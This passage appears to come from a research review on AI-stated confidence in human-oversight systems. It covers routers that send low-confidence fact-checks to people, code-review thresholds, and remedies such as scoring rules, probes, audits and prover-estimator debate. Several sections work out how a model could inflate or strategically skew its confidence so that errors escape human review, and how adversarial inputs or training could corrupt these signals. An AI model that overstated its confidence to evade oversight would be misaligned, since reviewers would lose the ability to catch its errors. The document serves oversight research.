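Routing helped because the AI's accuracy fell faster than the raters' as the AI's confidence fell. On the 280 sentences at or below the confidence threshold, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new sentences.

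Even when the AI's stated confidence was honest, the router missed many errors. The published percentages imply that the AI gave about 236 wrong verdicts, 111 on the 280 low-confidence sentences that people reviewed and 125 on the rest. Reviewing 15% of the sentences therefore gave people a chance to correct 47% of the errors.

### What false confidence would cost

If the AI had also reported high confidence on those 280 sentences, the router would have accepted all its verdicts, and accuracy would have fallen from 89.3% to the AI's own 87.7%. The drop is only 1.6 percentage points, but 111 more wrong verdicts would have passed without human review, nearly doubling the number of unreviewed errors.

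The drop is small because human review also introduces errors. In a later wave, individual raters without help were right on 61.5% of the low-confidence sentences the AI had got wrong, and on 71.3% of those it had got right. At those rates, a person reviewing the 280 sentences would correct about 68 of the AI's errors and overturn about 49 of its correct verdicts. Average accuracy reflects only the difference between these two numbers, but an overseer looking for dangerous output would probably care much more about the 68 corrected errors.

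The damage would be worse if false confidence fell mostly on the wrong verdicts. The last row of the table shows the extreme case, using the individual raters' accuracy.

| The AI's reported confidence | Sentences sent to people | Wrong AI verdicts nobody reviews | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 280 | 125 | 89.3% |
| High on all 280 | 0 | 236 | 87.7% |
| High on the 111 it got wrong | 169 | 236 | 85.1% |

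In the last case, routing does worse than accepting every AI verdict, because people review only sentences that the AI judged correctly. An overseer who checked the reviewed cases would also find no AI errors and might wrongly conclude that the AI was too cautious. No real model could sort its errors this perfectly, but any tendency in that direction has the same effect.

Monitoring overall accuracy would be a poor way to notice the problem. A difference of 1.6 points between two separate batches of 1,918 sentences is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance. A sudden drop to zero in the number of cases sent to people would be a better sign, but that could also happen because the AI had improved.

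### Why agreement is harder to inflate than a stated number

The router that Jain and colleagues tested relied on agreement among the fact-checker's repeated runs (about 33 usable ones per sentence), not on a confidence number the model stated. A model can inflate a stated number by writing a higher one, but to inflate agreement it has to give the same verdict in separate runs, without access to the other runs' outputs.

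Suppose the model calls a sentence accurate in 20 of 33 runs, an agreement of 0.61. To reach 0.90, it would have to change its verdict in ten of the other 13 runs. But one changed verdict would pass a threshold of 0.62, so agreement gives little protection to cases just below the threshold.

Repeated runs of a model can also agree on answers the model is unsure of. A model could follow a fixed rule, such as calling every doubtful sentence accurate, and its runs would agree without any coordination. Ordinary training could also make runs agree more often, even on questions the model can't settle, if reward optimization pushes the probability of the most likely answer towards 100%, as Xie and colleagues argue.

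Still, agreement can be informative when a stated number is useless. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested the small on-device language model that Apple makes available to app developers. On factual questions, its stated confidence averaged 98.8%, with an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance. About 68% of its answers were wrong but had a stated confidence of at least 80%, so a router that sent only answers below 80% to human reviewers would have let all of those errors through.

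Agreement among five samples did much better, with an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on school mathematics. When Pandey and colleagues withheld answers on which the samples disagreed, accuracy on the remaining answers rose from 43% to 83%. This method requires several model runs per question and leaves some questions unanswered. Larger models' stated confidence is often more informative than this one's.

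### What helped the reviewers

Routing leaves people with the cases where the AI is least reliable, so the AI's advice could easily mislead them. Jain and colleagues tested this by showing different parts of the fact-checker's output to separate groups of about 72 raters each. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences. Figures marked with ~ are estimates based on the published regression coefficients and accuracies.

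| What raters saw | All 280 | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | ~72% | ~65% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict and confidence | ~68% | ~78% | ~53% |
| Search results, quotations, explanation and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | ~43% |
| The same, plus confidence | ~69% | 84% | ~46% |
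| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | ~69% | ~58% |

Only search results with quotations significantly improved overall accuracy. They helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Explanations shown with verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but they also led people to accept many of its errors. Neither a verdict on its own nor displays with explanations but no verdict significantly improved overall accuracy or caused significant over-reliance.

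The two opposing outputs, which resembled a one-round debate, didn't cause over-reliance but didn't help either. Raters had twice as much text to read as in the next longest display, and the researchers hadn't trained the model to argue both sides.

The experiment provides less evidence about confidence itself. A verdict with a confidence figure caused significant over-reliance (p = 0.042) and a verdict alone did not, but the two effects may have been almost the same size. Adding confidence to the explanation and verdict made little difference. The confidence figures were also low and had not been inflated. Raters saw the word "low" next to a percentage, along with warnings that the AI could be wrong, and still followed its mistaken verdicts. The experiment didn't test a falsely high figure, which could well have done more harm.

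Paying for accuracy didn't solve the problem. In another set of groups, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right. When the AI was wrong, those who saw its explanation and verdict were still right only about 40% of the time, compared with 67% for those without help.

### Better raters, worse assistance

The value of assistance changed as raters gained experience. In a third wave, with raters from the same pool, individuals working without help were 82.7% accurate on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, they were 74.1% accurate, up from 67.3% in the second wave.

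Quotations no longer gave these raters a significant advantage. The full display, with explanation, verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the 280 sentences to 70.0%. The same display without confidence caused no significant drop, although the researchers didn't report a direct comparison of the two displays.

| Help for raters on low-confidence sentences, third wave | Overall accuracy with routing |
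|---|---|
| None | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Search results, quotations, explanation and verdict | 89.3% |
| The same, plus confidence | 88.9% |

Some of the two-point gain from 89.3% to 91.3% may be due to practice. The 89.3% came from the first wave of raters, while the 91.3% came from a separate round of 264 raters that was open to everyone who had taken part before. Experienced raters without any AI help reached 90.3%, though with fewer votes per sentence.

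Routing itself stayed useful because people were still better than the AI on the sentences they received. An organisation would need to keep checking this as its reviewers and models change.

### When the reviewer knows less than the AI

Sending a case to a person helps only if the person can add something. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested reviewers who knew little about the subject. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language.

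Participants first estimated the probability of each answer. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions, and revised their estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final estimate. They knew the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

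The research questions made no significant difference. People who had them were right 73% of the time, and people without them were right 74% of the time. Both groups did about as well as someone who accepted every answer from the AI. For the problems GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

In both groups, research made people more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. They moved less towards wrong answers than right ones, but many treated finding no contradictory evidence as confirmation. One participant, who had struggled to understand a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

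How much confidence should rise after a fruitless search depends on how likely the search was to expose an error. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time and a search exposes a fraction $f$ of its wrong answers, with no false alarms. If the search finds nothing, then

$$P(\text{AI right} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25(1 - f)}$$

When a search finds no errors, it justifies raising confidence from 75% to 94% if it would expose 80% of errors, but only to 79% if it would expose 20%. A reviewer who doesn't know the subject probably can't tell which kind of search they have done.

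An extended version of the paper, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), describes ten more people who answered the same questions without seeing the AI's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as the other groups, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who saw the AI's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Because the group had only ten people, this is weak evidence that the AI's answers held back the best reviewers, but it is consistent with both other groups' scores clustering around the AI's own accuracy.

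A preliminary experiment with 192 people and the older GPT-3.5 gave similar results. People who talked to the model before answering were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone (75%). Those who first read arguments for both answers reached 73%. In an exploratory analysis, Recchia and colleagues found that these arguments improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong.

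Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 study in which people working with a model did better than either did alone. On factual questions, participants who reached the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who didn't (4.5 on average, against 5.6). The researchers suggest that many people answered the questions they knew and otherwise deferred to the model, but longer conversations could also be a sign of harder questions. If the researchers are right, the advantage of such teams will shrink as models learn whatever their users know.

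None of these experiments varied the AI's stated confidence. They matter for routing because a person's approval may add little to the AI's own verdict. In the fact-checking experiment, people could search the web for evidence about single sentences, and they did better than the AI on the cases they received. But on specialist questions, sending every doubtful case to a person could still help very little.

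### Confidence thresholds in working code review

Some companies already use confidence to decide what people review. Meta's RADAR system, which Adams and colleagues describe, can approve and merge code changes without human review. By May 2026 it had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. Its AI reviewer approves a change only if it finds no sign of risk, its confidence is at least 8 out of 10, and every part of the change belongs to a safe category, such as removing unused code.

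Besides that score, RADAR uses a separate model's prediction of how likely each change is to cause a production incident, meaning a failure in a live service. By default, changes written by people qualify only if they are among the 5% with the lowest predicted risk. Some AI-written changes qualify if they are among the lowest 50%, provided the type of task that produced them has a good record, including no incidents in the past 60 days. So false confidence from the AI reviewer would not be enough by itself to get a risky change through. But the same reviewer also decides whether a change is safe, so one misreading of the code could distort both that decision and its confidence.

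RADAR-reviewed changes caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers reversed them a third as often. Much of this difference could reflect selection, since the system picks out low-risk changes. Reversals and incidents also count only problems that somebody notices, so while they are a good measure of code that breaks a service, they are a poor measure of undiscovered security holes.

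DeputyDev, a code review assistant built at the Indian healthcare company TATA 1mg, uses confidence to decide which comments developers see. According to *DeputyDev* (Khare, Saini and colleagues, 2025), the model states a confidence score for each comment it makes on a piece of code, and the system deletes comments that score below a threshold. This spares developers from weak complaints, but if the model finds a real bug and gives its comment too low a score, nobody sees the warning.

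In a 30-day trial, median review time was 0.41 hours with DeputyDev and about 0.77 hours without it. The trial measured speed, so it can't show whether reviewers missed more bugs. It also tested an earlier design in which one model did the whole review, whereas Khare and colleagues describe the confidence filter as part of a later design with several specialised agents.

### When somebody else changes the model's confidence

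The material an AI reviews often comes from a person or company that wants a particular verdict. If they can influence the AI's confidence, they can influence whether a human checks their submission. This can happen even if the model is well calibrated on ordinary material and has no aim of its own.

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, showed that changes to a model's input can shift the confidence it states. Some of these changes were small and meant to preserve the input's meaning. The researchers tried to lower stated confidence and reduced its average by up to 30%. The altered inputs also often changed the model's answers. Averaging stated confidence over several samples did not prevent the effect, and most of the common defences they tried either failed or made things worse. Most of the tests used Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5,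 with some checks on larger models, so newer models may be more robust.

Lowering confidence can do harm in both kinds of system. With a router like the one in the fact-checking experiment, it would send people many unnecessary cases and leave them less time for important ones. With a filter like DeputyDev's, it could hide a valid warning. Raising confidence would be more useful to someone trying to avoid human review, but Obadinma and Zhu didn't test that.

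Measuring agreement between runs may not protect against this kind of tampering. Each run produces its verdict without access to the others, but all of them use the same material. If a misleading document leads to the same wrong verdict in most runs, agreement will be high and the router will accept that verdict. Anyone who can publish a page that a web-searching fact-checker is likely to find could mislead it in the same way.

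## What would make stated confidence safer to use?

A developer can reward truthful reports during training, or read the model's confidence from its internal activations. An overseer can adjust the model's stated confidence based on its past accuracy, or change the protocol so that the judge relies on it less. Most of these remedies need known answers at some stage, which are scarcest for the tasks where overseers most need help.

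### Rewarding truthful reports

Suppose training penalizes the model by its Brier score, the squared distance between its stated confidence $c$ and the outcome $y$. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected penalty is

$$E[(c-y)^2] = p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The model's stated confidence $c$ affects only the term $(c-p)^2$, which is smallest when $c = p$. Honest reporting therefore minimizes the penalty, but small exaggerations increase it very little. If $p$ is 60%, reporting 95% adds 0.1225 to the penalty, while reporting 65% adds only 0.0025.

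This makes the Brier score easy to distort. If the model also gains $bc$ from being believed, its expected reward is

$$E[R] = bc - (c-p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative $b - 2(c-p)$ to zero gives

$$c^* = \min\!\left(1,\; p + \frac{b}{2}\right)$$

With $b = 0.2$, a model that should say 70% does best by saying 80%. All confidence levels below 90% rise by the same ten points, so the overseer can still tell better answers from worse ones. But the model reports 100% for every answer with at least a 90% chance of being right, so the overseer can't tell a 90% answer from a 99% one. Making the Brier penalty $k$ times as large reduces the exaggeration to $b/(2k)$.

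A judge who accepts only answers above a confidence threshold distorts the reports more. Suppose the model receives a fixed bonus $B$ when its stated confidence reaches $t$. If an answer's true chance of being correct, $p$, is below $t$, the model gains by reporting $t$ instead whenever $(t-p)^2 < B$. With $t = 0.8$ and $B = 0.04$, the model reports 80% for every answer whose true chance is between 60% and 80%, so the judge can't tell those answers apart.

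### Keeping the answers honest too

A reward for calibration alone has an obvious loophole. A model can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The method that Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond Binary Rewards* closes this loophole by adding one point for a correct answer:

$$R = y - (c-y)^2$$

With truthful confidence, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which rises with the chance of being right. An honest attempt at a question with a 40% chance of success scores 0.16 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer scores 0. Without the extra point for a correct answer, the honest attempt would average −0.24, so the deliberately wrong answer would score higher.

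Models do learn to use this loophole. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained a small Qwen model with many rewards. When the reward scored only confidence, accuracy fell almost to zero on all four question sets. A reward that included correctness but doubled the Brier penalty did well on one set of mathematics questions, but on a set of reading questions with some sources removed, it cut accuracy from 42% to 29%, with the largest relative losses on the hardest questions. Some models answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. This limits how far a developer can increase $k$ to outweigh a bonus for being believed, unless the reward for correctness increases with it.

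Another way to close the loophole is to leave the answers out of the training. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had the model write its answer first, then trained only the confidence figure that followed. They used a logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, which penalizes wrong answers given with near certainty much more heavily than the Brier score.

### How well the training works

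The table compares models trained with a scoring rule to models trained without one. The comparison model for Damani, Tan and their colleagues was trained only to answer correctly, and the one for Bani-Harouni and colleagues is the model before the extra training.

| Study and test questions | Calibration error without the rule | With it | AUROC without the rule | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, same task as training | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
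| Damani and colleagues, six other question sets | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Tan and colleagues, same task as training | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, same task as training | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, medical exams | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, common-sense questions | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

On familiar tasks, the training nearly eliminated calibration error, and accuracy stayed within about a point of the comparison model's. The training also improved discrimination in every row, including the common-sense questions, where calibration didn't improve.

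The method of Damani and colleagues improves calibration less on unfamiliar tasks. MIT EECS's announcement, *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, says the method cut calibration error by up to 90%. That matches the result on the training task, but the cut was about 54% on the six other question sets. The announcement also says that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse than in the base model. That was true on the other question sets, where calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46, but on the training task it fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model became much more accurate.

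Changing the training reward improved calibration more than changing the prompt. Damani and colleagues also prompted the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but its calibration error on the training task fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an error of 0.09 even when the prompt told it to skip that analysis.

All these models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of late 2026, and no one in these experiments rewarded them for being believed. The results show that a scoring rule can correct overconfidence learned in training, but not that it would still work if a judge rewarded certainty.

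### When nobody knows the answer

A scoring rule needs $y$, so somebody has to know whether the answer was right. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that an AI judge or a reward model could supply this verdict where exact checking is impossible. But the scoring rule would then reward the model for predicting the judge. If the judge accepts a share $a_R$ of right answers and $a_W$ of wrong ones, the best report is

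$$c^* = p\,a_R + (1-p)\,a_W$$

A judge who accepts 85% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones would train the model to state 67.5% confidence in an answer with a 30% chance of being right. If the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, the model does best by stating 90% every time. That figure would be perfectly calibrated as a forecast of the judge's verdict, but it wouldn't help anyone find the judge's mistakes.

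The alternative is to train on questions with known answers and hope that the calibration carries over. The evidence that it carries over to unfamiliar subjects is mixed, and difficulty may be a bigger obstacle than subject matter. Tan and colleagues divided their mathematics questions into thirds by how often a different model solved them. Their Brier-trained model had an overall calibration error of only 0.02. On the hardest third, it stated about 50% confidence on average but was right 31% of the time. On the easiest third, it stated 86% and was right 95% of the time. These two errors largely cancelled out in the overall figure.

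Any model that can't fully recognise hard questions will show this pattern, however truthful it is, because it answers some of them with the confidence that suits an average question. An overseer who sends the model only hard questions would still see systematic overconfidence. In another of the team's experiments, a model trained on questions of mixed difficulty was tested only on hard ones, and its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 12 percentage points.

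A developer can reduce overconfidence by choosing a reward that penalizes overstated confidence more than understated confidence. One such reward cut overconfidence on the hardest third of questions from 19 points to 11, but slightly increased underconfidence on the easiest third. That is probably a good trade for an overseer who worries mainly about accepting errors. However, another such reward reduced accuracy on a harder set of mathematics questions from 42% to 26%, although in theory worse answers should not have increased the model's reward.

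Researchers could test transfer better by training a model only on questions that a weak judge can check, then testing it on harder questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't. Even after a good result, a model might still behave differently on work it expects nobody to score.

### Reading confidence from inside the model

If a model's internal activations contain a better estimate of whether its answer is correct than its stated confidence, an overseer could use that estimate instead. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for such an estimate in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of the model's activations.

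Miao and Ungar used one probe to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. In the Qwen model, the first probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual share of correct answers, even though the prompt never mentioned confidence. The cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so the model's stated confidence depended on something almost unrelated to the signal for accuracy.

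When the model only rated its chance of solving a problem, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy in the model's activations overlapped slightly (a similarity of up to 0.26), but they opposed each other (as low as −0.63) when the prompt asked it to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one reply. Overseers without access to a model's activations can still use this finding by asking for confidence in a separate request.

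Miao and Ungar correct a model's stated confidence in two stages. First, a probe reads the activations at the end of the question and estimates the model's chance of answering correctly. Then, while the model states its confidence, the system adds a vector to the activations, sized so that the stated figure should match the estimate. To find the vector, they had the model rate its confidence on the same questions under 11 prompts that encouraged different levels of confidence, and subtracted its average activations when it stated low confidence from those when it stated high confidence.

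| Model | Calibration error of ordinary stated confidence | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

These results come from one set of mathematics problems and use the average of 50 confidence reports per question. The probe makes its estimate before the model answers, so it can detect a hard question but not a slip the model makes halfway through an easy one. An overseer who can run the probe could display its estimate and ignore the model's statement, so changing what the model says mainly helps readers who see only text.

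Probes also need known answers to learn from, and they may transfer worse than trained statements. Bani-Harouni and colleagues fitted a probe to the same trivia questions they used to train the model. On those questions, the probe was slightly better calibrated than the trained model's statements. On common-sense questions, its calibration error was 0.48, worse than the 0.28 of the untrained model's own statements. On medical exams, its AUROC was 0.55, compared with 0.66 for the trained statements.

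### Could training corrupt the internal signal?

Training that rewards confident text doesn't directly reward changing the accuracy signal. A strategic model may need to keep that signal accurate, because it must distinguish doubtful answers from sound ones to overstate its confidence selectively. That makes probes one of the more promising tools against strategic miscalibration.

The protection would weaken if the probe became part of training. A developer who rewarded the model when the probe showed high confidence would reward any change in the activations that raised the reading, whether or not accuracy improved. Repeatedly choosing the model version with the best probe readings would have a similar effect, but more slowly. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the probe out of the reward and refitting it on fresh questions after each round of training.

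There is little evidence on how ordinary post-training affects the accuracy signal. Miao and Ungar found that vectors taken from base models still raised and lowered the stated confidence of the instruction-tuned versions, so the direction for stated confidence partly survives post-training. They did not run the same test on the accuracy signal. Damani and colleagues fitted a probe to a model they had trained only for correctness, and the probe barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.55). However, they read only the final layer and reported no probe of the model before training, so the signal may already have been weak before training.

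### Correcting reports from past results

An overseer with a record of a model's past answers can replace each confidence figure the model states with the share of past answers at that figure that were right. If answers stated at 90% confidence were right 60% of the time, the interface shows 60%. This doesn't require retraining the model or looking inside it.

The table shows what this does for two invented models. Both answer equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions and are right 60% of the time overall. One overstates its confidence but still ranks its answers correctly, while the other always states 95%.

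| Questions | Share right | Inflating model states | After correction | Flat model states | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 99% | 90% | 95% | 60% |
| Medium | 60% | 90% | 60% | 95% | 60% |
| Hard | 30% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 60% |

The correction leaves both models perfectly calibrated. Before the correction, a judge who accepts answers with a confidence of 70% or more would accept every answer from either model, and 40% of those answers would be wrong. Afterwards, the judge accepts only the inflating model's easy answers, of which 10% are wrong, and none of the flat model's answers. The correction doesn't change either model's AUROC, which is 0.78 for the inflating model and 0.50 for the flat model.

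The models that Tan and colleagues trained on mathematics differed in a similar way. The one trained only for correctness stated about 99% confidence on average and was right 67% of the time. Changing all its confidence figures to 67% would lower its Brier score from 0.32 to about 0.22. The Brier-trained model was equally accurate but scored 0.15, because its confidence also varied with the quality of its answers. Recalibration can't close that gap, for the same reason that an overseer who knows about bluffing can't recover the information it destroyed.

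Recalibration also assumes that future answers will be like past ones. A new model version, a harder set of questions or a tampered document can change the share of answers that are correct at a given stated confidence. Correcting for average overconfidence would barely have changed the Brier-trained model's stated confidence, even though it was far too high on hard questions.

The model may also respond to the correction. Under the linear bonus $bc$, subtracting ten points from every report doesn't change the incentive, because each extra point of stated confidence still earns the model the same amount. With an acceptance threshold, a correction can change what the model reports, since it will aim for whatever figure now secures acceptance. An overseer who knew the size of the bonus could set the threshold to allow for this. In the earlier example with $B = 0.04$, raising the threshold from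 80% to 100% would restore the intended standard, because the Brier penalty for overstating by more than 20 points would exceed the bonus for acceptance. In practice, the overseer would have to estimate $B$, and the method works only if the model faces a Brier penalty as well.

### Hiding confidence and auditing it

The simplest change is to show the judge evidence instead of the model's stated confidence. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, search results with quotations helped inexperienced raters without making them over-reliant, though the benefit faded with practice. Hiding the confidence figure works whatever caused the miscalibration, but it also discards the information in an honest report. An organisation could keep some of that information by using the figure to decide which cases people review while hiding it from the reviewers, but that decision would remain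 as vulnerable to false confidence as before.

An interface that deleted hedges and percentages could leave every answer sounding certain, because readers rely on plain statements about as much as on confident ones. To avoid this, it would have to show the evidence separately from the model's prose, and the judge would have to be able to assess that evidence.

Random audits keep the confidence statement and make it riskier to exaggerate. The overseer checks a fixed share of answers, chosen by lot, so confident answers are as likely to be checked as any others. Searches in late 2026 found no published experiment on auditing confident answers in this way, but the effect on incentives is easy to calculate. If the overseer audits a share $d$ of answers and applies the Brier penalty only to those, the best report becomes

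$$c^* = \min\!\left(1,\; p + \frac{b}{2d}\right)$$

With $b = 0.2$, auditing half the answers doubles the exaggeration from 10 points to 20. If the developer audits only a tenth, the model does best by claiming 100% on everything. The developer can offset this by multiplying the penalty on audited answers by $1/d$, where $d$ is the fraction audited, so each audited answer counts ten times when $d$ is 0.1. The average incentive is then the same as with full checking, but the training signal is noisier because it depends on fewer answers.

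Audits also help an overseer estimate how many of the verdicts a router accepts are wrong. In the fact-checking experiment, about 7.6% of the AI verdicts above the confidence threshold were wrong. If the AI had claimed high confidence on every sentence, the figure would have been 12.3%. An overseer who knew the usual rate could detect that rise about 80% of the time by having reliable fact-checkers audit about 300 accepted verdicts. Rare failures are much harder to catch. If one confident answer in a thousand is dangerously wrong, a random audit of 200 confident answers will find no dangerous errors 82% of the time.

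An audit is only as reliable as the auditor's ability to establish the truth, so it suits work that takes a lot of effort to check but can be checked. If nobody can settle a question, however hard they try, the auditor has nothing to compare the stated confidence with.

### Making one side answer for its probabilities

Prover-estimator debate is designed to extend human checking to arguments too large for a person to review. It addresses a weakness in recursive debate, in which a debater breaks a claim into subclaims and the opponent picks one to dispute. A dishonest debater can choose the subclaims so that one must be false but neither side can find it, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is actually the product of two primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and asserts that each range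 contains none. The opponent can quickly test that the number isn't prime, but finding a factor could take more time than any computer has available. The opponent then can't show which subclaim is false, so the claim survives and the debater can keep sounding certain.

The protocol in Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. The prover answers the question and defends the answer, while the estimator only assigns probabilities. The debate runs as follows:

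1. The prover states an answer, and the estimator states the probability that the original claim is true.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the current claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. The protocol compares what these probabilities imply about the current claim with the estimator's earlier figure for it. The prover gains if they differ in the direction it predicted and loses if they differ in the other direction.
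5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2.
6. In the last round, a human judges a claim small enough to check directly, and that verdict takes the place of the estimator's next set of probabilities.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. If, in the last round, the estimator gives a claim probability $\hat{p}$ of getting a favourable verdict and the true probability is $P$, a prover that answers "too high" gains $\hat{p} - P$ on average. An estimator that gives 90% when the true probability is 60% therefore loses 0.3 on average, and an accurate one loses nothing. Earlier probabilities have to agree with later ones, so the estimator can't start out overconfident and quietly lower its estimate before the human looks.

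The estimator's uncertainty also protects against arguments with a hidden flaw. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the whole argument no chance. The prover will probably contest the estimate for a true subclaim, which is only ten points too low, so it gains little. The human sees only one narrow question at the end, not the prover's sweeping claims of certainty.

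### What the guarantee assumes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under several conditions, the prover answers almost all questions correctly at equilibrium. The prover must be able to break the problem into subclaims that it can answer correctly, and the human must judge the final claims correctly. The argument must also be stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't easily overturn the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$, and the protocol works best when $\rho$ is small.

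If two-thirds of studies find a drug effective, overturning the claim that most do means overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so $\rho = 4$ however many studies there are. A proof with 50 steps that all have to be right has $\rho = 50$. A dishonest estimator could say that each step is 98% likely to be right and that the proof is certainly wrong, because exactly one step fails. The ten-subclaim estimator used the same pattern of probabilities honestly. The protocol can't distinguish the honest use from the dishonest one, so it rejects fragile arguments even when they are true. An honest estimator can still avoid losing to a false argument that isn't stable, so the protocol errs towards caution.

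The estimator needs roughly eight times as much computation for each extra subclaim per round, so each round can have only a few. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows like $\rho^d$, where $d$ is now the number of rounds. For five rounds, that is about a thousand debates when $\rho = 4$ and over 300 million when $\rho = 50$.

The guarantee also holds on average over many questions, so it gives little assurance about a single verdict. It describes an equilibrium and doesn't show that training will reach one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a related requirement, which is evidence that the model isn't passing up substantial reward. A model that did so deliberately could behave differently from what the theorem predicts. An earlier version of the proof defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects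 this.

### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | What it needs | Which error it addresses | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule in training | Known answers to training questions | Trained-in miscalibration, including poor discrimination | The judge rewards certainty, or the work differs from the training questions |
| Internal probe | Access to activations, and known answers to fit the probe | A gap between the model's estimate and its statement, whether trained-in or strategic | New subjects, or training that changes the signal |
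| Recalibration | A record on similar tasks | Steady inflation from any cause | Flat reports, or a model that changes its behaviour |
| Hiding confidence | Evidence that the judge can assess | Over-reliance on stated figures | Assertive tone remains, and honest information is lost |
| Random audits | A slow but reliable check | Overstatement from any cause, including tampering | Rare errors, and questions nobody can settle |
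| Prover-estimator debate | Stable arguments, a capable prover and sound human verdicts on small claims | False certainty about claims too large to check | True but fragile arguments, or training that misses the equilibrium |

Scoring rules have the strongest experimental support, but only against miscalibration caused by training, on questions with known answers. Tampering also defeats several of the other remedies. A probe measures the model's estimate after a misleading document has already influenced it, and a past record can't correct for a kind of tampering it doesn't include. An audit can catch these errors because the auditor checks the answer against the truth and doesn't need to know why the model was confident.

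Audits also supply the known answers that scoring rules, probes and recalibration depend on. By checking a few hundred randomly chosen answers from its own hard tasks, an organisation can test whether a correction fitted on benchmarks still works on those tasks. Audits are therefore the natural remedy to fund first, even though their effect on a model's reports has so far only been calculated.
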